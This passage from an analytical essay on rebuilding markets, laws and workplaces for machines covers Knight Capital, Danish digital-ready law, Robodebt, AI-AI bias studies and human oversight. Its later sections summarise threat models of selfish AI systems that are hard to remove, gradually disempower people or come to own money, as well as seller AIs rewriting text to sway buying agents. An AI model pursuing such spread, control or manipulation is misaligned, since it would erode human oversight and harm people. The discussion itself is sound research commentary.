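About a quarter of the jumps had almost reversed after a single trade, but about 30% had recovered by less than a fifth after 50 trades. The average jump was about 1.4 or 1.5%, and very few exceeded 5%, so almost none would trigger a circuit breaker set at 10%. A threshold that high may be sensible, since stopping trading thousands of times a year would cause its own problems. But someone who sold during one of these falls could still get a bad price.

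### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software error. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened.

Knight's order router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

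In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's programmers reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function they intended to delete. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight didn't require anyone to check the work.

On the morning of 1 August an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". The first went out at about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

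When trading began at 9:30, the eighth server started filling customers' orders with Power Peg. Without the counter, it kept trading after the orders were filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 small orders turned into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake.

Senior staff at Knight saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. The firm's main risk monitor relied entirely on people watching it, gave no automatic warnings and didn't display the limits. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so some of its figures were wrong.

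The technology team tried to fix the problem while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. This made things worse, because those servers then began using Power Peg too. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes.

Speed made the error much more expensive, but people had plenty of time to prevent it. The SEC thought a simple check by a second person could have found the missing code. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

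After trading began, an automatic limit would probably have helped more than better staff. For example, the router could have compared the orders it was sending with the orders it had received, and stopped when they didn't match. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. An SEC rule adopted in 2010 required brokers to have controls that prevented mistaken orders and kept the firm within its financial limits. Knight agreed to pay $12 million for breaking the rule, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under it.

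A circuit breaker on share prices would have been a poor substitute, because a firm can lose a great deal of money across many stocks without moving any one price far enough to trigger a pause. Knight traded 154 stocks by mistake, but the SEC identified only 37 whose prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Even those moves may not have triggered a pause, since they could have taken longer than five minutes.

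### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions so that tiny differences in speed would matter much less. An exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, treat them as simultaneous, and then match them at a single price.

Suppose a firm is offering a share at £10.01 when news raises its value to £10.05. In today's continuous market, the fastest buyer gets it for £10.01 and makes four pence. In a batch auction, the firm has until the end of the auction period to cancel its offer. If it doesn't, several buyers have to outbid one another for the share. This pushes the price towards £10.05, so most of the gain goes to the firm that made the offer.

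A 10-microsecond lead would still help if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of a period, when a slower firm would miss the deadline. But if each period lasted a tenth of a second, those 10 microseconds would be only one ten-thousandth of it, so firms would have much less reason to pay for faster equipment.

Batch auctions would still leave trading to algorithms, since a tenth of a second is too short for a person to read a price and respond. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim defend batching as better suited to machines, because continuous markets are designed as if computers and communications were infinitely fast. On this view, batching is close to what Floridi calls enveloping, because it adapts the market to a limitation of the computers. Budish, Cramton and Shim also expect more shares to be on offer at each price, which should make mini flash crashes less likely.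 This is plausible given the difference between Apple and Goldman Sachs, but it remains a prediction.

Speed bumps are a smaller change, in which the exchange deliberately delays some messages. To prevent sniping, a speed bump has to delay orders to trade while firms, or the exchange acting for them, update outdated prices, because delaying every message equally wouldn't change which came first. Delaying orders this way protects slower firms that provide liquidity, but a buyer who responds to a price on the screen may find that it has changed.

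Several exchanges made proposals of this kind between 2015 and 2019, including the Investors' Exchange, the Chicago Stock Exchange and the London Metal Exchange. Regulators had to rule on some of them, but as of 2021 Aquilina and colleagues saw no broad consensus on what rules, if any, were appropriate. Exchanges may also be reluctant to end the races, because they sell the co-location space and data feeds that fast firms need. In a 2023 presentation at the NBER, an American economics research organisation, Budish was still arguing for batch auctions.

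## Laws, public services and company reports written for software

Stock exchanges already had precise rules about whose order came first when people did the trading, so computers could apply them easily. Many laws are harder to automate because they require officials to use judgement, for example about what would be best for a child. A government that wants software to decide such cases has to change the law or find a way around the judgement. Denmark has a policy of writing laws that software can apply. In Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme, officials left the law unchanged and used software that didn't follow it.

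### Denmark's seven principles

In January 2018 all the parties in the Danish parliament agreed that new laws should be ready for digital administration. The requirement took effect that July. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Guidance on digital-ready legislation* (2018) sets out seven principles for ministries to follow when they draft a bill:

- Rules should be simple and clear.
- Citizens and businesses should be able to deal with authorities digitally.
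- Software should be able to process cases, fully or in part.
- Authorities should share definitions and reuse data they already hold.
- Authorities should handle data securely.
- Authorities should use existing public IT systems, such as the national digital mailbox.
- The law should make it easier to prevent fraud and errors.

A ministry can depart from a principle if it explains why in the notes to the bill. Røhl, Plesner and Motzfeldt (2025) point out in *Digitaliseringsklar lovgivning i Danmark* that a law that doesn't follow the principles is still valid.

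The agency illustrates the third principle with the phrase "majority of the year". Officials may interpret this phrase differently, so the agency suggests "more than 250 calendar days per year", which leaves no room for interpretation. Software can apply this test by comparing two numbers, if somebody has recorded the days.

The new wording also changes who qualifies. Someone who lived in Denmark for 200 days of a year was there for the majority of it, but would fail the 250-day test. The agency meant its example only to contrast a vague criterion with an objective one, but it also shows how a change that seems to benefit programmers can alter people's rights.

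The agency says officials should still judge each case when deciding how often a divorced parent may see a child. For other decisions, it suggests studying how officials decided past cases. If they nearly always relied on the same few facts, parliament can turn those facts into fixed criteria and leave only the unusual cases to officials.

The agency argues that this would give specialists more time for complicated cases. But the Danish finance ministry's *Enkle regler, mindre bureaukrati* (2017) sets a government target of 1 billion kroner in administrative savings in 2020 and 3 billion in 2025. If ministries meet it by employing fewer people, the remaining specialists may have no more time than before.

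### Faster payments and automatic fines

In August 2020 the Danish parliament decided to give 1,000 kroner to everyone who had received certain public benefits in April of that year. Software could find these people in existing registers and pay them without anyone examining their cases. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's review *Afdækning af indsatsen for digitaliseringsklar lovgivning* (2025) reports that 2.2 million people received the money over eight days. Spending one minute on each person would have taken officials about 37,000 hours.

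The payment also treated people equally, since everyone with the same entry in the register got the same amount. Anyone the software missed because of a mistake in the register could apply separately. This was an easy case for automation because the rule was simple, the data already existed, and the people affected were receiving money.

Another Danish law adapts legal responsibility to what a camera can detect. Some cities have environmental zones that restrict older diesel lorries, buses and vans. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021) describes how cameras read number plates and software checks each vehicle's age and filter in the vehicle register. A number plate doesn't identify the driver, so the law makes the owner responsible unless the driver accepts responsibility. This is close to what Floridi calls enveloping,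 except that parliament adapted a legal rule, rather than a physical space, to the machine's limitations.

Automation can also change when people get to put their side of a case. The Danish tax authority can use money it owes someone to pay off that person's debts to the state. A 2015 bill allowed it to do this without first hearing from the debtor or looking into the debtor's finances. Debtors could object afterwards through a fast-track procedure.

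The bill's explanatory notes defended this with figures from 2012, when the authority made almost 900,000 such deductions, worth about 6.2 billion kroner. The tax tribunal decided only 132 complaints that year and upheld four of them, at least in part. This is some evidence that mistakes were rare, but it could also mean that people didn't notice mistakes or didn't know how to complain. Correct deductions may also have harmed debtors with little money.

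### What the Danish evaluations measured

According to the agency's 2021 evaluation, the share of bills that complied with the principle on automation rose from 9% in the parliamentary year 2018–19 to 31% in 2019–20. The principle was relevant to only about half of the bills. If all the compliant bills were in that half, the compliance rate among relevant bills rose from about 20% to 60%.

The agency's own staff made these judgements, and they assessed only the bills that ministries sent them, about 100 a year. The figures measure how ministries wrote bills, not whether citizens got quicker or more accurate decisions.

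The agency asked interest groups and researchers whether the policy had helped digitisation respect people's legal rights. Half thought it had helped at least somewhat, while a third thought it had helped only slightly or not at all. Similarly, 47% saw at least some effect on efficiency and 26% saw little or none. This is weak evidence either way, because respondents gave overall impressions and many said they didn't know.

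By 2025 ministries were adopting about 80% of the agency's recommendations, but none was systematically revising laws from before 2018, so software still has to work with many older laws that were not written for it. Other governments have copied parts of the policy. Germany and Norway have their own principles, and the European Commission decided that from 2025 it would check all its new legislative proposals for digital readiness.

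### Arne's pension

The best evidence of the limits of the Danish approach comes from an early retirement pension that the Social Democrats promised before the 2019 election. People called it the Arne pension, after Arne Juhl, a 59-year-old brewery worker who appeared in the party's campaign. The party wanted objective criteria so that people with long working lives would have a genuine right to retire early. After the election, the parties that agreed on the law also wanted to automate the pension as far as possible.

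Under the main rule in 2022, people who had spent 42 years in the labour market by age 61 could retire one year early, those with 43 years could retire two years early, and those with 44 years could retire three years early.

A year in the labour market was much harder to define. The law relied mainly on past contributions to ATP, a compulsory pension scheme. For 1971 to 1977, an adult who had paid half the full annual contribution was credited with a whole year. From 1978 the threshold was two thirds. Other rules covered apprentices, the self-employed, parents on leave, people who had worked abroad and many others. A separate regulation added 64 sections.

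Røhl and colleagues conclude that rules can't be both simple and objective when they apply to people with complicated lives. Parliament could have counted only full years of ATP contributions, which would have been easy to automate. But this would have excluded some of the people it wanted to help.

The data were also incomplete. Far more applicants than expected had to look for evidence in the National Archives, where staff generally had to search by hand. An old tax record might show someone's income without showing whether it came from a job or a benefit. In November 2021 parliament had to pass another law so that the archives could serve pension applicants first, and it gave the archives 12.1 million kroner for the work.

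Officials then had to judge whether an applicant's evidence was good enough, which restored some of the discretion parliament had tried to remove. They also misapplied the rules. In a ruling published in 2023, the national appeals board examined five cases and corrected the pension authority's interpretation in all of them. One calculation converted old earnings into working hours at 36.21 kroner an hour instead of 32.84. Five cases are too few to show how common such errors were, but they show that detailed criteria don't guarantee correct decisions.

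Another problem came from one badly chosen definition. For the new pension, the authority deducted pensioners' other income according to the month the income related to. The national income register didn't reliably show that month, so software could calculate only provisional payments. Most Danish pensions use the month in which income is taxed, which the register always records.

ATP, which runs the system, had warned the ministry about this, and the ministry agreed. But nobody corrected the bill's explanatory notes, and officials later felt bound by them. The government was in a hurry to keep its promise and introduced the bill on the day the public consultation ended. More time might have prevented this problem, but it wouldn't have made people's working lives simpler.

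### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt also depended on income data that didn't match the law, but Australian officials used it anyway. The scheme began in 2015 and was meant to recover benefit overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains that the Department of Human Services compared these reports with tax office information. It spread a person's annual earnings evenly across the fortnights.

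Suppose a student earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stopped work and claimed benefits for the other half. She earned $26,000, an average of $1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. She truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but averaging would make it look as if she had failed to report $1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights, or $13,000 in all.

Income averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report for the official inquiry, explains in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that it is unlikely to work for people without standard full-time jobs. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year doesn't match the tax year.

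A staff member reviewing the student's case could have asked when she had worked. Robodebt largely removed this check, and people who disputed a debt had to prove what they had earned. For the oldest debts, this meant finding payslips from about five years earlier.

Danish law makes the authority responsible for investigating. Motzfeldt (2024), in *An emerging new sub discipline within Danish Administrative Law*, warns that mistaken decisions in digital administration threaten this principle in Denmark too. Robodebt shows how much harm can follow when a government leaves the investigation to the citizen.

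The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that the department's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. In its final report, published in July 2023, it called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism". According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

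By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, but the government continued with it until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals had repeatedly rejected averaging. Those decisions helped the people who had appealed, but the department went on averaging other people's incomes.

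The commission also criticised the ombudsman's office and the information commissioner's office, two of the bodies meant to supervise the government. It made 57 recommendations, including one for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

A clerk with a calculator could have done the sums. Automation mattered because it let the department raise debts against hundreds of thousands of people without paying staff to examine each case. Officials and ministers were responsible for that choice, so it is wrong to call Robodebt a computer error.

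Changing Australia's law to match the data, as a supporter of Denmark's policy might suggest, would have suited the software but defeated part of the law's purpose. If benefits had depended on annual income, the tax office's figures would have been enough. But people who earned money in one half of the year might then have received less help when they had no income in the other half. Whiteford found that averaging was completely inconsistent with the social security policies that Australian governments had developed since the 1980s.

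Denmark's records of public debts contained many errors because authorities had kept them in different ways. Checking millions of debts by hand would have been very expensive, so parliament let the tax ministry apply standard assumptions where there was reasonable doubt about the data. This also made it easier to deduct money from people's wages automatically. Unlike those used in Robodebt, these assumptions have a clear legal basis, but they can still be wrong about a particular person, so debtors need a realistic way to correct them.

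### Company accounts that software checks first

In Denmark, software also examines company reports before any official does. Under a law against accounting fraud, the Danish Business Authority can check company registrations and accounts as they arrive. If the software finds an error that is beyond doubt, it rejects the filing immediately, and the company can correct the mistake before it causes trouble.

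The authority can also compare a company's annual report with information from other bodies, such as the tax authorities. It uses these risk checks to help choose companies for closer investigation. Robodebt made similar comparisons but treated a mismatch as evidence of a debt. The Danish procedure seems much safer, because a mismatch may have an innocent explanation that an investigator can find.

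Companies have to adapt their reports for digital filing to work. In a 2004 bill on digital tax returns, the Danish government called paper appendices a significant obstacle. It expected companies to welcome the change because it would reduce their paperwork. That is plausible for companies that already keep their accounts on a computer, since they would no longer have to print figures for an official to read or retype.

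Software can check every company report, whereas officials can examine only some. But it will find only the errors its checks cover. A fraudulent company could invent figures that add up and agree with other records, so the authority still needs people to check whether the business behind the figures is real.

### People who can't use the digital route

About one in five Danish adults has some difficulty dealing with public authorities digitally. When an authority requires people to use its online service, it must offer an alternative to those who can't reasonably be expected to use it. Official guidance mentions homeless people and people with disabilities, dementia, poor digital skills or language difficulties. Someone who can use the service but would rather talk to an official has a much weaker claim to an alternative.

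Each authority used to decide what evidence it needed before excusing someone from an online service, so a person could face different rules at different offices. Since 2023, people exempt from the national digital mailbox can use that exemption to avoid compulsory online services as well. This makes the services easier to avoid, because an official only has to check whether the person is exempt. People still have to ask each authority, and the relevant law must allow another kind of service.

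Some laws provide a paper option for a particular task. Danes can support a new party's bid to stand for election by making a voter's declaration online, or on paper if they can't use the digital mailbox. Without the paper option, those people would lose a way to take part in politics.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also gives people some protection against decisions made entirely by software. A country can authorise such decisions in its own law if it provides suitable safeguards. According to the Danish agency, one sufficient safeguard is the right to appeal to a higher authority where a person considers the complaint. People may therefore have no human contact until after the software has decided, and an appeal is of limited help to someone who needs the money immediately or doesn't understand the decision well enough to challenge it.

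There is little evidence on how well these protections work. The 2025 Danish review found that ministries differed in how carefully they identified the groups a bill would affect and how much they consulted those groups. In 2023 Institut for Menneskerettigheder, Denmark's human rights institute, called for a law requiring authorities to assess how new digital services would affect people's rights and to publish the results. Such assessments could reveal problems before a service opened, but authorities would also need to count how many people asked for another way to get the service and how many were given one.

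## Whether rebuilding gives machines a competitive advantage over people

Rebuilding gives machines a competitive advantage if it makes machine work cheaper or better relative to human work. Measuring this requires the cost of both kinds of work before and after rebuilding, but hardly any owners publish all four figures. An invented example shows how to compare the figures and why progress in AI can make rebuilding more or less worthwhile.

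### The cost of packing a box

Suppose a company packs 100,000 boxes a year in a building laid out for people. Packing by hand is cheaper there, so the company employs people. It could convert the building to suit machines for $1 million. The invented costs per box are:

| | By hand | By machine |
|---|---|---|
| Building laid out for people | $10 | $12 |
| Converted building | $14 | $6 |

After converting, the company packs by machine and saves $4 a box, or $400,000 a year, so it recovers the $1 million in 2.5 years, ignoring interest. Packing a box by machine used to cost $2 more than using a person and now costs $8 less. Of this $10 change, $6 comes from cheaper machine work and $4 from people working less efficiently, perhaps because the aisles have become too narrow to walk down easily.

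The lost $4 does not affect the payback, because the company no longer pays anyone to pack by hand. The company would have the same reason to convert if hand packing rose to $40. But if people still had to pack one box in ten, the average cost would be $6.80 and the payback would take just over three years. The lost human performance would then cost the company $40,000 a year, so keeping the aisles wide might be worthwhile.

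The payback time also depends on the company's size. A rival that packs 10,000 boxes a year would need 25 years to recover the same conversion cost. If the large company cut its price to $8, it would still have $200,000 a year to put towards the conversion, while the rival would lose $2 on every box. California's small tomato growers faced a similar problem with the harvester.

### When the machines improve

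If better AI lets a machine pack a box for $7 in the old building, the company can replace its packers without converting the building. Converting it would save only another $1 a box and take ten years to pay back. Waymo's cars are in a roughly similar position, since they can already use ordinary streets.

People lose the packing work in this case too, because machines pack a box for $7 and people for $10. But the building still suits people, so the company could go back to hand packing at $10 a box if the machines failed or became more expensive. In the converted building, hand packing would cost $14 a box.

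The same progress might also cut the machine's cost in the converted building from $6 to $2. Converting would then save $5 a box and pay back in two years, faster than in the original example. In stock markets, for example, trading firms kept paying for faster connections long after computers had overtaken people.

The result depends on where the improvement helps most. A robot that gets better at finding objects in a mess gains more in the old building, while one that moves faster may gain more where nothing is in its way. Halving both original machine costs, to $6 and $3, would lengthen the payback to about 3.3 years, but cheaper packing might bring in more orders and shorten it again.

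Progress in machines also makes it risky to convert early. Suppose that one year after the company converted, the cost in the old building fell to $7. The company would have recovered $400,000 by then and would need six more years to recover the rest. A rival that had waited could use the better machines without paying for a conversion.

### Natural selection and AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects competition to favour AI systems far more widely. He starts from conditions for natural selection set out by Richard Lewontin, the biologist who also wrote equations for how organisms and environments change each other. The conditions are that individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others.

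Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all these conditions. Companies adapt systems to different jobs, developers base new systems on old ones, and customers buy more of those that seem useful. He also points out that the Price equation, a general description of how a trait changes from one generation to the next, doesn't mention genes. It can be written as

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz),

where z is the trait, w is the number of successors each individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term on the right measures whether individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second measures whether the successors differ from the originals.

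A company can change which of its robots become more common by adding markers to its floor. Suppose half of the robots can read the markers. The company might replace each of these with three of the same kind, and each of the others with one of their own kind. The share that can read markers would then rise from 50% to 75%. Without markers on the floor, the ability wouldn't help, and the share would probably stay the same.

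Selection among robots doesn't by itself show that robots will do better than people. To argue that they will, Hendrycks relies on the abilities he expects AI to have. He says that microprocessors run at least a million times faster than human neurons, and that AI systems can copy themselves and share what they learn. He also treats automation as a sign that selection favours AI over people.

The claim that rebuilding gives machines a competitive advantage over people seems weaker than the rest of the argument. People who lose their jobs to a machine don't die out, so "fitness" here has to mean something like a share of the available work. Whether AI takes most of that work depends on what it can do and what it costs. Fast processors don't guarantee that it will, as Amazon's trouble with robotic picking shows. Natural selection explains why good designs spread, but a good enough design may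 not exist.

Hendrycks also expects selection to produce "selfish" systems, meaning systems whose behavior helps them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. For example, a system that is hard to remove will tend to stay in use. Rebuilding can make an ordinary machine harder to remove without the machine doing anything. Once rebuilding has raised the cost of hand packing from $10 to $14, the company has more reason to keep the machine.

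One of Hendrycks's examples shows that such advantages can end. Microsoft's Internet Explorer benefited because some websites required it and users couldn't remove it. As web technology changed, the browser stopped working properly on many sites and people abandoned it. Microsoft released the final version in 2022. An environment may not suit a machine for long if other people can change that environment too.

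Hendrycks accepts that people could weaken selection by coordinating across companies and countries, though he says this would require unprecedented cooperation.

### Whether companies that keep people involved lose

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI to become better and faster than people at deciding what to buy, where to invest and how to run supply chains. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would then lose business to companies that give AI more control, and might eventually be unable to compete.

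They expect the pressure to grow for several reasons. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, but may need years to train a person. If workers and employers expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to invest in the skills it needs. Human performance could therefore decline even in places nobody had rebuilt. In the packing example, the cost of hand packing in the old building might rise above $10 because fewer people had learned to do it well.

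Kulveit and colleagues also point out that employers must pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but face few equivalents for AI. Suppose $2 of the $10 for hand packing is tax. If the government moved that tax from people to machines, packing would cost $8 whether done by hand in the old building or by machine in the converted one, so converting would save nothing. Part of the machine's advantage may therefore come from rules that a government could change.

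The claim that companies must give up human control is plausible for some markets, but Kulveit and colleagues support it mainly with reasoning about incentives. The evidence from earlier rebuilding is mixed. Toyota did better than more automated rivals in the 1980s, and slower trading firms still made many of the offers in London's market. Human checking also costs less than doing all the work by hand. If checking added 50 cents to the $6 cost of machine packing, a company that used both would still have a large advantage over one that packed by hand. It would lose to a rival without checks only if customers cared about the 50 cents and the rival's extra mistakes cost less than that.

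Kulveit and colleagues use a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, to illustrate what might happen to pay as AI takes over more tasks until none are left for people. In the model, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. The early rise makes sense because the remaining human tasks can become more valuable when machines do everything else cheaply. If the model is right, rising wages wouldn't be good evidence that workers were safe. But the model assumes that every task can be automated within a fixed period, and it doesn't separate the effects of better AI from those of surroundings that suit AI better.

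Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that becomes disempowered with little resistance. He says their account includes feedback that makes the process worse but none that slows it. His historical examples of resistance include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks resistance could be stronger this time because many of the affected workers are highly skilled and may be better able to organise.

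He also doubts that the same process would happen everywhere. The European Union emphasizes workers' rights more than the United States does, and China's government controls its economy more directly. Political choices can also settle which technology survives. In 1846, for example, a British law ended a dispute between railway companies over the width of their tracks.

Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the problem and act together, but they expect companies that profit from AI to use their money to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička admits that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect.

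His argument also doesn't show that one company can afford to keep people when its rivals don't. It is relevant to firms because a law or an industry-wide union agreement can bind the rivals too, so that no company loses business by complying. This would be harder in industries where foreign companies sell to the same customers under different rules. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether governments and unions can impose common rules before the companies that benefit from AI become too powerful to regulate.

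### Whether AI systems favour AI-written text

A machine can also have an advantage over a person because another machine is choosing between them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that as AI systems read and pass on more of what people produce, culture may come to favour work that AI finds easy to understand. Shopping and hiring are good places to look for this effect, since an AI system there may choose between offers written by people and offers written by AI.

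In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared human and AI descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five language models wrote descriptions, then chose between each AI description and a human one. For products, each of the five models chose descriptions by OpenAI's GPT-4 between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges.

An earlier version, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), describes how the product test worked. GPT-4 turned a human advertisement into a list of features, and a model wrote a new advertisement from the list. The researchers then asked a model to choose a product for a client, not to judge which advertisement was better written. A model that consistently chose the AI version therefore seemed to be treating its style as evidence of a better product.

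The human comparison in that version was rough, because the judges were research assistants rather than shoppers. It also gave a different result for scientific papers, where people chose GPT-4's abstracts 60% of the time, so the AI may have written better abstracts. Laurito and colleagues considered this part of the evidence inconclusive.

Some models also tended to choose whichever description came first. In the earlier product test, Llama 3 70B did so 83% of the time. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so this bias didn't favour either version, but it could hide a preference for one. Suppose a model picks the first description just because it comes first in 80% of trials, and prefers the AI version in 90% of the rest. It will choose the AI version only 58% of the time.

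A model might favour AI text in general or its own writing in particular. The difference matters to a seller, who in the second case would need separate text for each buyer's model. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used Laurito and colleagues' data to separate the two effects with the equation

y = μ + a + b + γ + e.

Here y is how often one model chooses another's text over human text, μ is the average, a is how attractive the writer's text is to every model, b is how much the choosing model likes AI text, and e is the remaining variation. The term γ applies only when a model judges its own work.

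Across the three sets of descriptions, γ was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The test would probably have detected an effect of five points but could have missed one of three or less. For products, the models chose GPT-4's text 41 to 59 points more often than people did. This is good evidence that these models all favored AI-written text, but the models are now old.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had models rewrite 2,245 human résumés and then act as recruiters. After controlling for quality, most major models showed a 67 to 82% preference for their own résumés over human ones. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the recruiter were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

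Telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, or having several models vote, reduced the bias by 17 to 63%. These results came from simulations, and a real employer may have a person read the shortlist or use other information.

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, studied a market in which every applicant used AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates for each job, and nine of the models scored the letters. The two small models that an applicant could run free on a laptop did worst with the evaluators as a group. In the most unfavourable pairing, about 1.8 of every 25 well-qualified candidates lost their place to less qualified ones because of the model that wrote their letter.

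In that comparison, the evaluators saw each candidate's CV as well as the letter. When they saw only the letter, their preferences for particular writing models were stronger, and the largest average advantage for any model was nearly four times as big. Pagan and colleagues traced most of the preferences to measurable features, such as readability and how closely a letter matched the job advertisement. Some evaluators favoured their own letters, but there was little sign of a hidden "fingerprint" beyond these features.

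This supports a warning by Laurito and colleagues that access to AI could become a "tax" on taking part in a market. Applicants who can't afford a good model may do worse than equally qualified applicants who can. But people who use AI to write their applications can share its advantage, so the experiments don't show that AI systems are winning jobs from them.

Sellers can also adapt to AI buyers. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes shopping agents with systematic preferences that sellers could exploit. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose from eight products, and then a seller's AI rewrote one product's description to appeal to the agent. The seller's AI could see how often the agent bought each product but was told not to invent features, so any extra sales would have come from presentation alone.

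In *Toolflation* (2026), ten AI sellers in each of 20 experimental markets could rewrite their tools' descriptions before each of 19 rounds. The buyers were Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The paper concludes that this rewriting distorts the market. If sellers win by changing descriptions, buyers may end up with worse tools even when their agents compare offers carefully.

### Redesign that makes things clearer for everyone

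Rebuilding for machines doesn't have to make things worse for people. "Codesign for Legibility", a post on the blog Structure and Guarantees, argues that developers should make difficult problems simpler instead of always building more complicated AI. It suggests measuring a problem's complexity by the length of the shortest model that captures it well enough. Developers would alternate between improving the model and changing the world so that a shorter model would be enough.

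In a simpler setting, ordinary rule-based software might work well enough to replace a language model. It would usually be faster, and people could check its logic or prove that it met certain requirements. For example, a website's API lets ordinary software do work that might otherwise need a language model. This helps software compete with people but may reduce demand for advanced AI.

The argument is strongest when people also use the improved setting. For example, clearer programming languages can help human programmers as well as AI, and the parts of IBM's Proprinter were easy for people to assemble. Suppose a clearer layout halved both original packing costs, to $5 a box by hand and $6 by machine. Machine packing would be much cheaper than before, but no cheaper relative to packing by hand. The company would save $5 a box by keeping its human packers, $1 more than it saved by converting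 the building for machines.

But some of the post's examples wouldn't be clearer for people. It suggests roads more like subway tunnels, which would suit automated vehicles but exclude pedestrians. It also predicts that AI agents will communicate in something simpler than ordinary language, which people might find harder to follow. Even a redesign that helps people can put them out of work. If hand packing fell to $8 and machine packing to $6, people would be better at the job than before, but the company would still choose the machine.

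The post doesn't measure how often people and machines both benefit, so it is weak evidence that the effect on people will usually be positive. It does give a good reason to check that effect in each case.

### Who gets the advantage

The company, not the packing machine, benefits when the machine is cheaper than a person. The company keeps the $400,000 a year it saves and can scrap the machine when it finds a better one. If rivals also convert, competition may force all of them to lower their prices, and most of the saving would then go to customers.

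The machine's supplier might get a large share too. Before the conversion, the company can keep packing by hand for $10. Afterwards, hand packing in the converted building costs $14. A supplier without competitors could therefore raise the total cost of machine packing from $6 to almost $14 and still keep it cheaper than hand packing there. The company could avoid some of this increase by restoring the old layout, but it would have to pay for the work. The $4 rise in the cost of hand packing, which didn't count when the company planned the conversion, now gives the supplier more bargaining power.

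The company would be much safer if other suppliers' machines also worked in the building. Owners therefore have a reason to choose common standards, or to sign a long contract before they convert their buildings. A government that wanted the savings to spread more widely could encourage standards that no single supplier controlled.

Workers can benefit as customers, or as owners if they hold shares. Kulveit and colleagues also mention government redistribution and a basic income. They use the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people remain well off but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. A worker who received a payment from the packing company's profits would have more money, but couldn't pressure the company by threatening to stop packing.

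AI systems could themselves hold an advantage if they controlled money. Hendrycks describes a fictional future in which companies give AI systems access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire people. Kulveit and colleagues consider the possibility that some systems may effectively own themselves. Unlike the packing machine, a system that could keep the $400,000 could spend it on converting more buildings to suit itself.

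## What rebuilding does to human oversight

A company can save money by rebuilding for machines and still become worse at supervising them. To oversee a machine, a person needs:

- time to act before a mistake does harm
- sight of what the machine is doing
- enough understanding to judge it
- skills that stay in practice
- the power to stop the machine

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) gives a similar list but leaves out practice. A person who lacks one of these may get little use from the others. For example, a stop button doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed a problem.

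### Time to act

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) reviewed research on people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge thought the right response to a failure depended on how fast it developed. If a plant can run for several minutes while an operator works out what is wrong, the operator can shut it down by hand. If it can fail within a few seconds, as some nuclear reactors can, only an automatic response is fast enough. She argued that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't make that response reliable and a failure would be unacceptable.

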